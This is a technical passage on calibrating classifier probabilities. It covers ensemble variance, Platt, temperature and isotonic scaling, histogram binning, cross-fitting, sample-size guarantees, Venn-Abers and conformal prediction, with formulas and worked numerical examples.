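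A low estimate for a large network may be correct. If wide networks trained on the same data make similar predictions, then random seeds contribute little to the reference variance, and an ensemble's estimate of that contribution should be small. The variance between datasets and the bias may still be large. With only a few hundred training images, a different few hundred would almost certainly change the predictions, so the low estimates that Fellaji and Pennerath report in that setting are hard to defend. Their experiments can't show whether the low estimates are correct for large networks with plenty of data, because they didn't include a reference distribution.

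### How far the toy results carry over

Some of the simulation results follow from algebra and hold for networks of any size. Training all the members on the same data gives no measure of how much a different dataset would change them. A fitted noise variance includes the squared error of the mean, as long as the network has not overfitted. The size of these effects, however, differs between settings. The dataset accounted for only a quarter of the variance in the taxi experiment, and this share depends on the amount of data, the design of the network and the length of training. The wave task was chosen to be hard to learn from the data provided, so its results show how badly the estimates can fail but may not be typical.

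The main obstacle to finding out is the computation needed for retraining. The taxi experiment needed 500 networks for its reference distribution, and the networks in its deep ensemble had fewer than a million weights each. A ResNet-18, a small image network by current standards, has about 12 million, and large language models have billions. Researchers could more easily build reference distributions for a series of small and medium-sized networks and check whether the bias and the parts due to seeds and datasets change predictably with size. The experiments on width by Fellaji and Pennerath and by Kirsch tracked only disagreement between networks trained on the same data, so they cannot show whether the bias and the part due to datasets fall along with it.

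## How Platt scaling and isotonic regression are fitted, and why training data will not do

Post-hoc recalibration has a narrower purpose than the methods in the last two sections. It corrects the single probability that a user sees, without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so one label per case is enough to fit it. Recalibration methods differ mainly in how flexible the fitted function is.

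### Platt scaling

A support vector machine outputs a score whose sign gives the predicted class, but the score is not a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, proposed training the machine as usual and then fitting an S-shaped curve to its scores. For a score $z$, the corrected probability of the positive class is

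$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The slope $a$ controls how quickly the probability rises with the score, and the shift $b$ moves the curve sideways. For a two-class network, $z$ is the logit of the positive class minus the logit of the negative class, so setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ leaves the network's probabilities unchanged.

Platt chose this curve because the scores within each class seemed to follow an exponential distribution. If their density is proportional to $e^{\lambda z}$ among positive cases and to $e^{-\mu z}$ among negative ones, Bayes' rule gives

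$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = (\lambda + \mu)\,z + \text{constant}$$

which is the same curve. An alternative was to fit a Gaussian to the scores of each class. But if the two Gaussians have different widths, the log-odds contain a $z^2$ term, and beyond some point the probability changes direction as the score rises.

The fit minimises log loss over the calibration cases:

$$-\sum_i \bigl[t_i \log q_i + (1-t_i)\log(1-q_i)\bigr]$$

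Platt did not set the targets $t_i$ to 1 and 0. With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative cases, the targets are

$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

Suppose 10 positive cases each score 1 and 10 negative cases each score $-1$. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve always lowers the loss, so the slope $a$ grows without limit. With the smoothed targets of 11/12 and 1/12, the best slope is $\log 11 \approx 2.4$, and the corrected probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08. With 1,000 cases in each class, the targets would be about 0.999 and 0.001, so the smoothing matters mainly for small calibration sets.

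Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, proved that this loss is convex in the two fitted numbers, so a fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They also found faults in Platt's published code. It used the last case's target for every case when computing the loss, and it set the logarithm of zero to $-200$. After they fixed the first fault, the code still averaged 589 overflow errors per fit on one dataset and ended with a slightly higher loss than their own version (158.6 vs. 157.8). Two programs offering "Platt scaling" can therefore give different probabilities.

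### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The second form needs only the original probabilities $p_k$, which helps when a provider does not release the logits. With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of the original 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As $T$ grows, all the probabilities approach $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches 1.

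Dividing the logits by a positive number does not change their order, so the ranking of classes for each input and the accuracy stay the same. With three or more classes, however, the ranking of different inputs by confidence can change. Suppose one image has logits of 2, 0 and $-20$, and another has 3, 0 and 0. The network's confidence is 0.88 for the first and 0.91 for the second. Dividing the logits by $T = 2$ changes these to 0.73 and 0.69. A hospital that sends the cases with the lowest confidence to a specialist might therefore send different cases after the correction.

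$T$ is usually chosen to minimise log loss on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro proved that this loss is convex in $1/T$, and that it has a single minimum if the network gets at least one calibration case wrong. The second result also requires the network to do better than guessing. A two-class network with a constant margin and only 40% accuracy, for example, would need a negative temperature. For any useful classifier, though, the fit is a quick one-dimensional search.

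At the best temperature, the corrected model's average log loss on the calibration set equals the average log loss expected under its own predicted probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro point out that one could match other quantities instead. An existing alternative chooses $T$ so that average confidence equals accuracy.

They also collect several results on what a change in temperature does:

- For every input, a higher $T$ spreads the probabilities more evenly, not only by entropy but by a wide range of other measures of spread.
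- Among all distributions with a given entropy, the rescaled one is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- The average predicted share of each class over a whole dataset need not become more even as $T$ rises, even though each individual prediction does.

Language models usually apply the temperature to one token at a time, so a higher temperature can make the whole text less random. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with two tokens, A and B. The model starts with A 51% of the time. After A, the next token is almost a coin flip, while after B it is almost certain. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of starting with A from 60% to 52%. The model then reaches the unpredictable continuation less often, and the entropy of the two-token text falls from 1.55 to 1.52 bits.

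### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Isotonic regression does not assume a formula for the curve. It finds the non-decreasing function of the score with the lowest squared error on the calibration labels, using the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the cases by score and give each one its own label, 0 or 1, as its starting value.
2. Find two neighbouring blocks of cases where the left value is higher than the right one. Merge them and give the merged block the average of its labels.
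3. Repeat until the values never fall from left to right.

For eight cases with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 in order of score, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Step | Values in order of score |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Merge cases 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Merge cases 6 and 7 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| Merge case 5 with cases 6 and 7 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1 |

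The result is a step function with four levels, and the top level is fitted to a single case. If a new case with an equally high score turns out negative, its log loss is $-\log 0$, which is infinite, and so is the average log loss over the test set. The same error adds at most 1 to the total Brier score.

A larger calibration set does not remove this problem. The top level is 1 whenever the highest-scoring case is positive, and the bottom level is 0 whenever the lowest-scoring case is negative, both of which are likely for any good classifier. One remedy is to add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative case to each block, which changes the levels in the example to 0.25, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67. But this can break the ordering. If a block of 1,000 cases with 900 positives comes just before a block with a single positive case, their smoothed values are 0.90 and 0.67. Limiting all outputs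 to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 keeps the order, although the limits are arbitrary.

Histogram binning, a simpler method, divides the sorted cases into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of positives there. With two bins of four, the scores in the example become 0.25 in the lower half and 0.75 in the upper half. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, used ten bins of equal size. Their data came from a charity that had to decide which past donors to write to. A correct ranking of donors was not enough for this decision, because a letter cost $0.68 and was worth sending only if the probability of a donation times its likely size exceeded that amount.

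Histogram binning requires the user to choose the number of bins. More bins preserve more of the differences between scores, but leave fewer cases for estimating each bin's frequency. Isotonic regression chooses its blocks from the data and prevents the estimated frequency from falling as the score rises, whereas in histogram binning a bin can by chance have a lower frequency than the bin below it.

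### What shape of error each method can correct

Platt scaling assumes that the true log-odds are a straight-line function of the score. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on which score is used. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling pushed the predictions of well-calibrated networks away from 0 and 1, as it might if they supplied probabilities instead of logits. For example, with a slope of $a = 6$ and a shift of $b = -3$, the curve turns probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 into 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. No choice of $a$ and $b$ leaves all probabilities unchanged when the inputs are probabilities, but $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ does when they are logits.

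The same distinction affects Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's advice on naive Bayes, which pushes predictions too close to 0 and 1. They considered an S-shaped curve the wrong correction for it and preferred isotonic regression. If the input is a logit, however, a slope below 1 moves extreme predictions away from 0 and 1. With a slope of 0.5, a logit of 4 becomes 2, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88.

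For two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and no shift. It can correct predictions that are too extreme or too cautious for both classes, but it leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged. Flach's tutorial on calibration describes classifiers that are overconfident for one class and underconfident for the other. All their probabilities need to move in the same direction, which temperature scaling cannot do. This problem can arise when a network is trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients but only 10% of the patients it is used on are sick. If the network was calibrated on the balanced data, the right correction is a shift of $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$, which turns 0.5 into 0.1.

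Isotonic regression assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. It can therefore correct an S-shaped error, a shift or an irregular distortion, but it needs more data than Platt scaling to do so reliably.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling assumes that the true log-odds between any two classes equal their logit difference divided by a temperature $T$ that is the same for every input. If this held and data were unlimited, the temperature that minimised log loss would also reduce calibration error to zero. Nixon and colleagues found that different temperatures minimised log loss and calibration error for a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Sampling noise can produce a small difference, but a large one means that no single temperature is right for all predictions.

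Even a perfect fit gives cases with identical scores the same corrected confidence. Suppose a network gives scans from two hospitals the same logits, but is right on 90% of the scans from one and 70% of those from the other. If each hospital supplies half of the cases, the corrected confidence is 80% for both.

### More than two classes

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning were designed for yes-or-no problems. The common extension, which Guo and colleagues describe, splits a problem with $K$ classes into $K$ questions of the form "is it class $k$?". It fits a separate correction for each question and then divides the corrected probabilities by their sum. For example, corrected probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 become 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. The division can leave the probabilities miscalibrated even if each one was calibrated beforehand. The separate corrections can also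 change the predicted class.

This approach leaves few positive cases for fitting each correction. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 held-out calibration images for CIFAR-100, so each of the 100 corrections had about 50 positive cases. For ImageNet, they had 25,000 images for 1,000 classes, so each correction had about 25.

Other extensions correct all the logits together. Matrix scaling replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $K$ shifts. With a hundred classes, it has 10,100 parameters, about two for every calibration image Guo and colleagues had. It overfitted badly in their tests. Vector scaling fits only one slope and one shift per class, or 200 parameters. On their image tasks, the fitted slopes were nearly the same for every class, which made it almost identical to temperature scaling.

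Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form $Wz + b$ that never changes the predicted class, whatever the logits. They therefore recommend it for very accurate classifiers. But changing the predicted class can help. In the hospital with 10% sick patients, the shift changes many predictions from "sick" to "healthy", and most of those changes are right. A more flexible method that preserves every predicted class has to be nonlinear. One approach uses a small network to choose a temperature for each input.

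### Why the fit needs unseen data

The network from the margin example in "Training experiments that show when networks become overconfident" shows what happens when the calibration cases are also training cases. It gives every answer with a margin of 3, which is a confidence of 0.95, and is right on all of its training cases but on only 80% of new ones. If it is right on a share $A$ of the cases used to fit the temperature, the log loss is lowest when confidence equals $A$. That happens at

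$$T = \frac{3}{\log\bigl(A/(1-A)\bigr)}$$

The table shows the result for different values of $A$. The last two columns give the effect on new cases, where accuracy is always 80%:

| Share right among the cases used for the fit | Best $T$ | Confidence on new cases | Log loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (held-out data) | 2.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
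| 99.9% | 0.43 | 0.999 | 1.38 |
| 100% (training data) | approaches 0 | approaches 1 | grows without limit |

Without any correction, the log loss on new cases is 0.65. Fitting the correction on held-out data lowers it to 0.50. Fitting it on training data that the network classifies with 95% accuracy leaves the predictions almost unchanged. At higher training accuracy, even short of 100%, the correction makes the overconfidence worse.

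Platt's smoothed targets do not solve the problem. With 5,000 training cases in each class, all classified correctly with a margin of 3, the target for the positive class is 5001/5002. The best slope is $\log(5001)/3 \approx 2.8$, equivalent to a temperature of 0.35. Mattei and Loureiro describe the smoothing as a way to correct for fitting the curve on training data, but Platt warned that training scores are misleading. A support vector machine places many training cases exactly on its margin, where the score is 1 or $-1$, and new cases are unlikely to have those exact scores.

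Isotonic regression fails on training data in the same way as Platt scaling. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana note that if every positive training case scores higher than every negative one, Platt scaling fits a curve that jumps straight from 0 to 1. Isotonic regression fits the same step because there is nothing to merge by pooling. Every new case that scores outside the gap between the two groups then gets a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and a single wrong prediction among them makes the log loss infinite.

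Zadrozny and Elkan thought it acceptable to fit histogram bins for naive Bayes on its own training set, and did so, although they advised separate data for most other methods. Naive Bayes estimates the effect of each input variable separately, so it has little capacity to memorise individual labels. With 95,412 people in the training set and only seven input variables, its scores on training cases and new ones should have been very similar, which cannot be assumed for a deep network.

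A held-out set can produce the same failure if it is too small. A network that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 calibration cases, and the best temperature is then zero. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T \ge 1$, so that the correction can never raise confidence, or adding a little smoothing to the fit, as Berta and colleagues do. Requiring $T \ge 1$ is safe for an overconfident network but prevents the correction of an underconfident one, such as one trained with strong label smoothing.

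### Using one held-out set twice

A network chosen because it did well on certain cases probably owes some of that success to luck, so a temperature fitted on those cases will be too low. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, however, see no drawback in needing a separate calibration set, because the same cases can also be used to choose a network's settings.

Suppose someone trains 20 networks, all with a margin of 3 and a true accuracy of 80%, keeps the one that does best on 1,000 held-out cases, and fits the temperature on those same cases. If the networks' errors are independent, the chosen network will be right on about 82.4% of the cases. The fitted temperature is then 1.94 instead of 2.16, which leaves the corrected network overconfident by 2.4 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, the overconfidence would be about 0.7 points. The real effect is usually smaller, because networks trained on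 the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Even 2.4 points is much less than the 15-point overconfidence that the correction removes.

Validation loss combines calibration error and refinement error, which complicates early stopping. Berta and colleagues tracked both for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the two reached their minimums at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimized neither. They recommend stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, since recalibration can remove the calibration error later.

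This procedure fits a new temperature on the held-out set at every check. The resulting loss is slightly too low each time, because it is measured on the same cases used for the fit. With only one fitted number, the bias is small and probably similar throughout training. Isotonic regression would be riskier here, because it can fit chance patterns in the held-out labels and so might favour a network whose scores happen to suit those patterns.

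*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested using the same held-out data twice, first to decide when to stop training an ensemble and then to fit its temperature. The test covered ensembles of four kinds of network, with 5% of the data held out and five random seeds. Temperature scaling gave no significant or consistent improvement on test data. The paper attributes this to the ensembles already being well regularised, with little miscalibration left. Early stopping may instead have matched the ensemble's confidence to the held-out cases, so that a temperature fitted on those cases came out close to 1 whether or not the ensemble was calibrated on others. Fitting a second temperature on fresh cases would show which explanation is right.

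A more serious error is to retrain the chosen network on the training and held-out data together and then fit the temperature on the held-out part, which is now training data. Keeping the temperature from before retraining is better, but it was fitted to a different network, whose logits may have had a different scale.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting lets every labelled case serve for both training and recalibration. Platt considered three ways to get honest scores. One was to hold out 30% of the data. Another was to leave out a single case, train on the rest, score that case and repeat for every case, which is very expensive. The compromise was three-fold cross-validation:

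1. Split the data into three equal parts.
2. Train a model on two parts and use it to score the third. Do this three times, leaving out a different part each time.
3. Put all the scores together and fit the correction on them.
4. Train a final model on all the data and apply the correction to it.

With 9,000 labelled cases, holding out 30% leaves 6,300 for training the network and 2,700 for fitting the correction. Cross-fitting uses all 9,000 for both, but requires training four times instead of once.

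The correction is then slightly wrong for the final model, because it was fitted to models trained on only two thirds of the data. Suppose those models are right on 78% of new cases and the final model on 80%, all with a margin of 3. The fitted temperature is 2.37, which gives the final model a confidence of 78%, two points below its accuracy. Using ten parts instead of three reduces this error, because each model then trains on 90% of the data, but it requires training eleven models.

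Separate training runs of a deep network can also produce logits on different scales. If two networks are both right 80% of the time but have margins of 2 and 4, they need temperatures of 1.4 and 2.9. A single temperature fitted to their combined scores would be about 2.3, which gives confidences of 70% and 85% instead of 80%.

A variant avoids both problems by skipping the final training. It keeps all the networks, corrects each one using scores from the part of the data that network did not train on, and averages the corrected predictions. Each correction is then fitted to the network that uses it, but with only one part of the data, and every new prediction requires running all the networks. The average of several calibrated forecasts also tends to be underconfident.

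Training a support vector machine or a small network on tabular data a few extra times costs little. Doing the same with a large network trained from scratch usually costs far more than collecting a few thousand extra labels. The cost for a fine-tuned network lies in between, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated, as long as the held-out cases were not in the pretraining data.

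## Mathematical results on how much held-out data recalibration needs

Any correction fitted on held-out data carries the sampling error of those data. Suppose a network is right on 80% of the cases in a bin. In a sample of $n$ such cases, the observed accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/n}$, so reducing it to 0.02 takes 400 cases. Histogram binning with 15 bins estimates 15 rates separately, which takes 6,000 cases at 400 per bin.

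Temperature scaling uses every case to estimate the same number. If every answer has the same margin, as in the earlier examples, the fitted temperature makes the confidence equal to the observed accuracy, and 400 cases give a standard error of 0.02 for every prediction. A classical approximation covers both methods. If the fitted function has the right form, estimating $d$ numbers from $n$ cases by minimizing log loss raises the expected log loss on new cases by about $d/(2n)$. The increase is 1/800 both for one number and 400 cases and for 15 numbers and 6,000 cases.

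Fitting fewer parameters restricts the shape of the correction. Suppose a two-class network gives 60% of cases a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and gives the rest a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right. Even with unlimited data, the best temperature is about 1.55, which changes 0.9 to 0.80 and 0.6 to 0.56. The confidence of 0.6 was already correct, so the correction makes it almost four percentage points too low.

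The results below all assume that the calibration cases and the new cases come independently from the same source. The section "Studies of recalibration when the data change" covers what happens when they don't.

### Binning, scaling and their combination

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* gives general rates for the number of calibration cases. Let $B$ be the number of bins and $\epsilon$ the tolerated calibration error, measured as a root mean square. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates are:

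| Method | Cases needed | With ten times as many bins | With half the tolerated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | $B/\epsilon^2$ | ten times as many | four times as many |
| Scaling (Platt or temperature) | $1/\epsilon^2$ | no bins | four times as many |
| Scaling, then binning | $1/\epsilon^2 + B$ | few more, if $B$ is much smaller than $1/\epsilon^2$ | about four times as many |

The combined method divides the calibration set into three parts:

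1. It fits a curve, such as Platt's, to the first part.
2. It uses the second part to choose bins that contain equal numbers of corrected scores.
3. It replaces every corrected score in a bin with the average of the curve's values there, computed on the third part.

Histogram binning averages labels, which are all 0 or 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.4 when the true rate is 0.8. The combined method instead averages values on a curve, which have a standard deviation of about 0.03 in a bin from 0.75 to 0.85, so two or three cases are enough for a standard error of 0.02. Only the first step of the combined method uses labels, so the other two could use unlabelled cases.

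The theorem behind the third row requires a smooth, one-to-one family of curves with a fixed number of parameters. It bounds the squared calibration error by $\epsilon^2$ plus twice the squared error of the best curve in the family. If the best curve has an error of 0.03, the bound on the unsquared calibration error never falls below 0.042. The theorem shows how the required number of held-out cases grows, but it contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate that number for a particular network.

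In a test with 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, the combined method had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. In simulations with a fixed number of cases, the squared error of histogram binning grew almost linearly with the number of bins, while the combined method's error hardly changed.

Binned outputs also make the result easier to check, because many test cases share each output. The number of test cases needed to estimate the squared calibration error to within half its value grows in proportion to $B$ for the ordinary estimator, but only to $\sqrt{B}$ for the debiased one.

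### Why guarantees without assumptions need discrete outputs

The rate for scaling holds only if some curve in the family is close to the truth. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, asked what anyone can guarantee without such an assumption. For a correction $h$ fitted on $n$ cases, they require

$$\mathbb{P}\Bigl(\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h(X)] - h(X)\,\bigr| \le \epsilon\Bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

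for every network and every data distribution, where the probability covers the draw of both the calibration set and the new case. They proved that if a correction is one-to-one, meaning that it keeps different outputs different, then no such guarantee with $\alpha$ below 0.5 can tighten towards $\epsilon = 0$ as $n$ grows. Platt scaling and temperature scaling are both one-to-one.

The reason is similar to the one that rules out a universal estimator of calibration error. With continuous outputs, calibration data look the same whether every label is a coin flip or each output has a fixed label that varies erratically from one output to the next.

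In the second world, the true frequency at a new case's output is that case's label. A one-to-one correction keeps each output separate, so the range from $h - \epsilon$ to $h + \epsilon$ must contain the label with probability $1-\alpha$. Because the data look the same in both worlds, this must also hold in the first. But the label there is a coin flip, and a range narrower than 1 cannot contain both 0 and 1, so it contains the label at most half the time. Therefore $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.5, which a constant prediction of 0.5 already achieves. Gupta and colleagues state a smaller lower limit, $(0.5-\alpha)/2$, which also does not shrink with more data.

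Histogram binning avoids the problem by giving many cases the same output. In the second world, about half the labels in each bin are 1, so an output of 0.5 is calibrated. Gupta and colleagues proved a guarantee for histogram binning that tightens with more data. Their impossibility theorem does not apply to isotonic regression, which also gives many cases the same output.

The second world is very unlike real data, because a real network is unlikely to be always right at a confidence of 0.8137 and always wrong at 0.8138. The theorem is therefore weak evidence against temperature scaling in practice. But it shows that any guarantee for temperature scaling has to assume something about how smoothly accuracy changes with confidence, and no finite calibration set can fully verify that assumption.

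### Histogram binning without a second split

Gupta and colleagues' guarantee for equal-count bins requires splitting the calibration set in two, one part to place the bin edges and the other to estimate the frequency in each bin. The original method uses every case for both, so the edges depend on the same cases that supply the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) proved in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* that this split is unnecessary.

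Suppose the edges are the scores of particular calibration cases, such as the 100th lowest, the 200th lowest and so on. Once the edges are known, the cases between two of them behave exactly like fresh independent draws from that range of scores. It is enough to leave the $B-1$ cases on the edges out of the averages. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the error in every bin is then at most

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2B/\alpha)}{2\,(\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1)}}$$

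If the edge cases stay in the averages, as in the original method, the bound grows by at most $1/\lfloor n/B \rfloor$.

The saving is large. The table gives the number of calibration cases for ten bins, a tolerance of 0.1 and a probability of 90%. The last row comes from a test on credit records, where the task was to predict which customers would default:

| | With a second split | Without it |
|---|---|---|
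| Proved sufficient for a randomly chosen new case | 17,500 | about 1,500 |
| Proved sufficient for every bin at once | not given | 2,900 |
| Sufficient for a random case in the credit test | 1,000 | 500 |

Even the better bound is about three times the number that sufficed in the test, because it must hold for every possible distribution. For the same reason, the formula requires more cases than the arithmetic at the start of this section, which gave 6,000 for 15 bins and a standard error of 0.02. The formula requires about 30,000 to guarantee, with 95% probability, an error below 0.04 (two standard errors) in all 15 bins.

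For a 90% guarantee in every bin, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 calibration cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. The corresponding bounds on the error are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. More bins preserve more of the differences between cases, so choosing the number of bins is partly a matter of judgement.

### Reusing the training data

The case against holding out any data is that the training set is usually much larger than a calibration set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bounded the error of histogram binning fitted on the network's own $n$ training cases. For two-class problems, the expected calibration error on new data is at most

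$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\,(I + B\log 2)}{n}}$$

The term $I$ measures how much the network's outputs reveal about which cases it trained on. It is defined for $n$ pairs of cases, with a coin flip deciding which case in each pair goes into the training set. $I$ is the information that the network's outputs on all $2n$ cases give about the flips. It is zero if the outputs reveal nothing about the flips and $n\log 2$ if they reveal every flip.

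For a network that has memorised its data completely, the bound is at least $2\sqrt{2\log 2} \approx 2.4$, which is useless because calibration error cannot exceed 1. Much milder overfitting also makes the bound useless. The network in the earlier margin example is right on all of its training cases and on 80% of new ones, with the same margin everywhere. In a fifth of the pairs, a wrong answer identifies the new case, so $I$ is $0.2\,n\log 2$ and the bound is about 1.05, while the true error after such a fit is 0.2. The bound falls below 0.1 only if $I$ is less than 0.2% of its maximum.

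Futami and Fujisawa compared the two approaches on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 4,000 and 20,000 training cases. They trained each network in the ordinary way and also with a method that adds random noise to every update, which limits how much the network can memorise. The table gives the gap in measured calibration error between the data used for the fit and new data:

| Task and training | 100 held-out cases | Reused training data |
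|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0085 | 0.0058 |
| MNIST, with noise | 0.0101 | 0.0072 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0139 | 0.0197 |
| CIFAR-10, with noise | 0.0109 | 0.0089 |

They conclude that reuse works better, but it did worse for the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the setting closest to common practice. The comparison also favours reuse because dividing 100 held-out cases among 15 or 27 bins leaves only four to seven per bin.

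The theoretical bounds have the same imbalance. For MNIST, the bound was 0.14 with reuse and 0.85 with 100 held-out cases. By the same formulas, matching the bound for reuse would take about 1,400 held-out cases for MNIST and about 6,200 for CIFAR-10. The reported bounds for reuse are also almost exactly what the formula gives when the information term is zero. They come from a tighter version of the theorem that counts only the information in two summary numbers. The estimate of that information was close to zero even for the CIFAR-10 network that did worse with reuse.

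Reusing the training data to fit the correction is therefore reasonable for a model that performs nearly the same on training cases and new ones, such as naive Bayes with few inputs. Checking whether a deep network does so requires labelled cases it has not trained on, and one could fit the correction on those cases instead.

### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and kernel recalibration

Sinaga and Nair (2025) prove in *Calibration Meets Reality* that the slope and shift fitted by Platt scaling converge to their true values as the calibration set grows. The theorem's only stated condition is that the true frequency rises with the score, but the proof also assumes that the frequency follows a logistic curve, without which the slope and shift have no true values. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't help in choosing the size of a calibration set.

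A classical result shows that if the true frequency never falls as the score rises, the typical error of isotonic regression shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of held-out cases. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times for Platt scaling when the true curve has the sigmoid shape it assumes.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L_2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, give a bound for a more flexible correction, kernel logistic regression. It adds up small curves centred on the calibration cases and penalises irregular results with a weight $\lambda$. For a common kernel, and if the computer finds the exact minimum, the smooth calibration error is at most

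$$\sqrt{\lambda} + \frac{30}{\sqrt{n\lambda}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the correction too stiff, which raises the first term, and a smaller one lets it follow chance patterns, which raises the second.

This guarantee covers continuous outputs without contradicting the impossibility theorem, because it applies to smooth calibration error, a different measure. That measure averages mistakes over neighbouring outputs, so the erratic jumps in the second world cancel out.

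The bound is too loose for choosing the size of a calibration set. With the best choice of $\lambda$, it shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$. It falls below 1, the largest possible error, only at about 15,000 calibration cases, and below 0.1 only at more than 140 million. Fujisawa and Futami also tested kernel recalibration on two sets of real images, using small networks. The error fell as the calibration set grew and generally rose when $\lambda$ was too large, as the bound predicts.

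### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction gives an exact guarantee for a calibration set of any size, but it outputs two probabilities instead of one. It adds each new case to the calibration set and runs isotonic regression twice, once with the new case labeled 0 and once with it labeled 1. The fitted values at the new case are the two probabilities, $p_0$ and $p_1$.

In the isotonic regression example, the eight calibration cases have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 in order of score. Suppose a new case scores higher than all of them. If its label is 0, pooling merges it with the four cases just below it, three of which are positive, so $p_0 = 3/5$. If its label is 1, it does not have to be merged with lower cases, so $p_1 = 1$. Ordinary isotonic regression would give this case a probability of 1.

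The guarantee is that the probability matching the true label is perfectly calibrated:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid p_Y) = p_Y$$

This holds because, when all $n+1$ cases have their true labels, each block's fitted value equals its share of positive cases. Since all the cases come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so if it falls in a block with a value of 0.6, it has a 60% chance of being positive. The argument requires held-out cases, because a network's scores on its own training cases differ systematically from its scores on new ones.

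A user does not know which of the two probabilities is right. With no calibration cases, $p_0 = 0$ and $p_1 = 1$ for every new case, and the guarantee still holds. More held-out data makes the guarantee more useful by narrowing the gap between the two probabilities, which is typically about $1/m$ for a block of $m$ cases.

Someone who needs a single number can use $p_1/(1 - p_0 + p_1)$, which is 0.71 in the example. This minimizes the worst-case excess log loss relative to using $p_1$ when the label is 1 and $p_0$ when it is 0. It also avoids the infinite log loss that isotonic regression can incur at the ends of the range. The exact guarantee for the pair does not carry over to this single number.

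### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It leaves the network unchanged and uses $n$ held-out labelled cases:

1. For each held-out case, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class.
2. Sort these numbers and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
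3. For a new case, output every class for which 1 minus the network's probability is at most $q$.

With 99 held-out cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest number. The new case's number is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the set contains the true class with probability 90%. This holds for any network and any distribution, provided ties are rare.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases in each set, the true coverage varies from one set to another around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is slightly under 1 point.

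Coverage differs from calibration. Suppose a method gives half of the patients a prediction set containing both "sick" and "healthy", which is always right, and gives the other half a single label that is right 80% of the time. The overall coverage is 90%, but a patient whose set contains only "sick" has an 80% chance of being sick. Gupta and colleagues give an example in the opposite direction, where every label is a coin flip. A prediction of 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated and as precise as possible, but any method with 90% coverage must output both classes for at least 80% of cases.

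In two-class problems, temperature scaling does not change the prediction sets, because it changes the scores from the first step but not their order. An overconfident network therefore produces the same sets as its recalibrated version, so valid coverage is not evidence that the network's confidence is calibrated.

### Averages, subgroups and single cases

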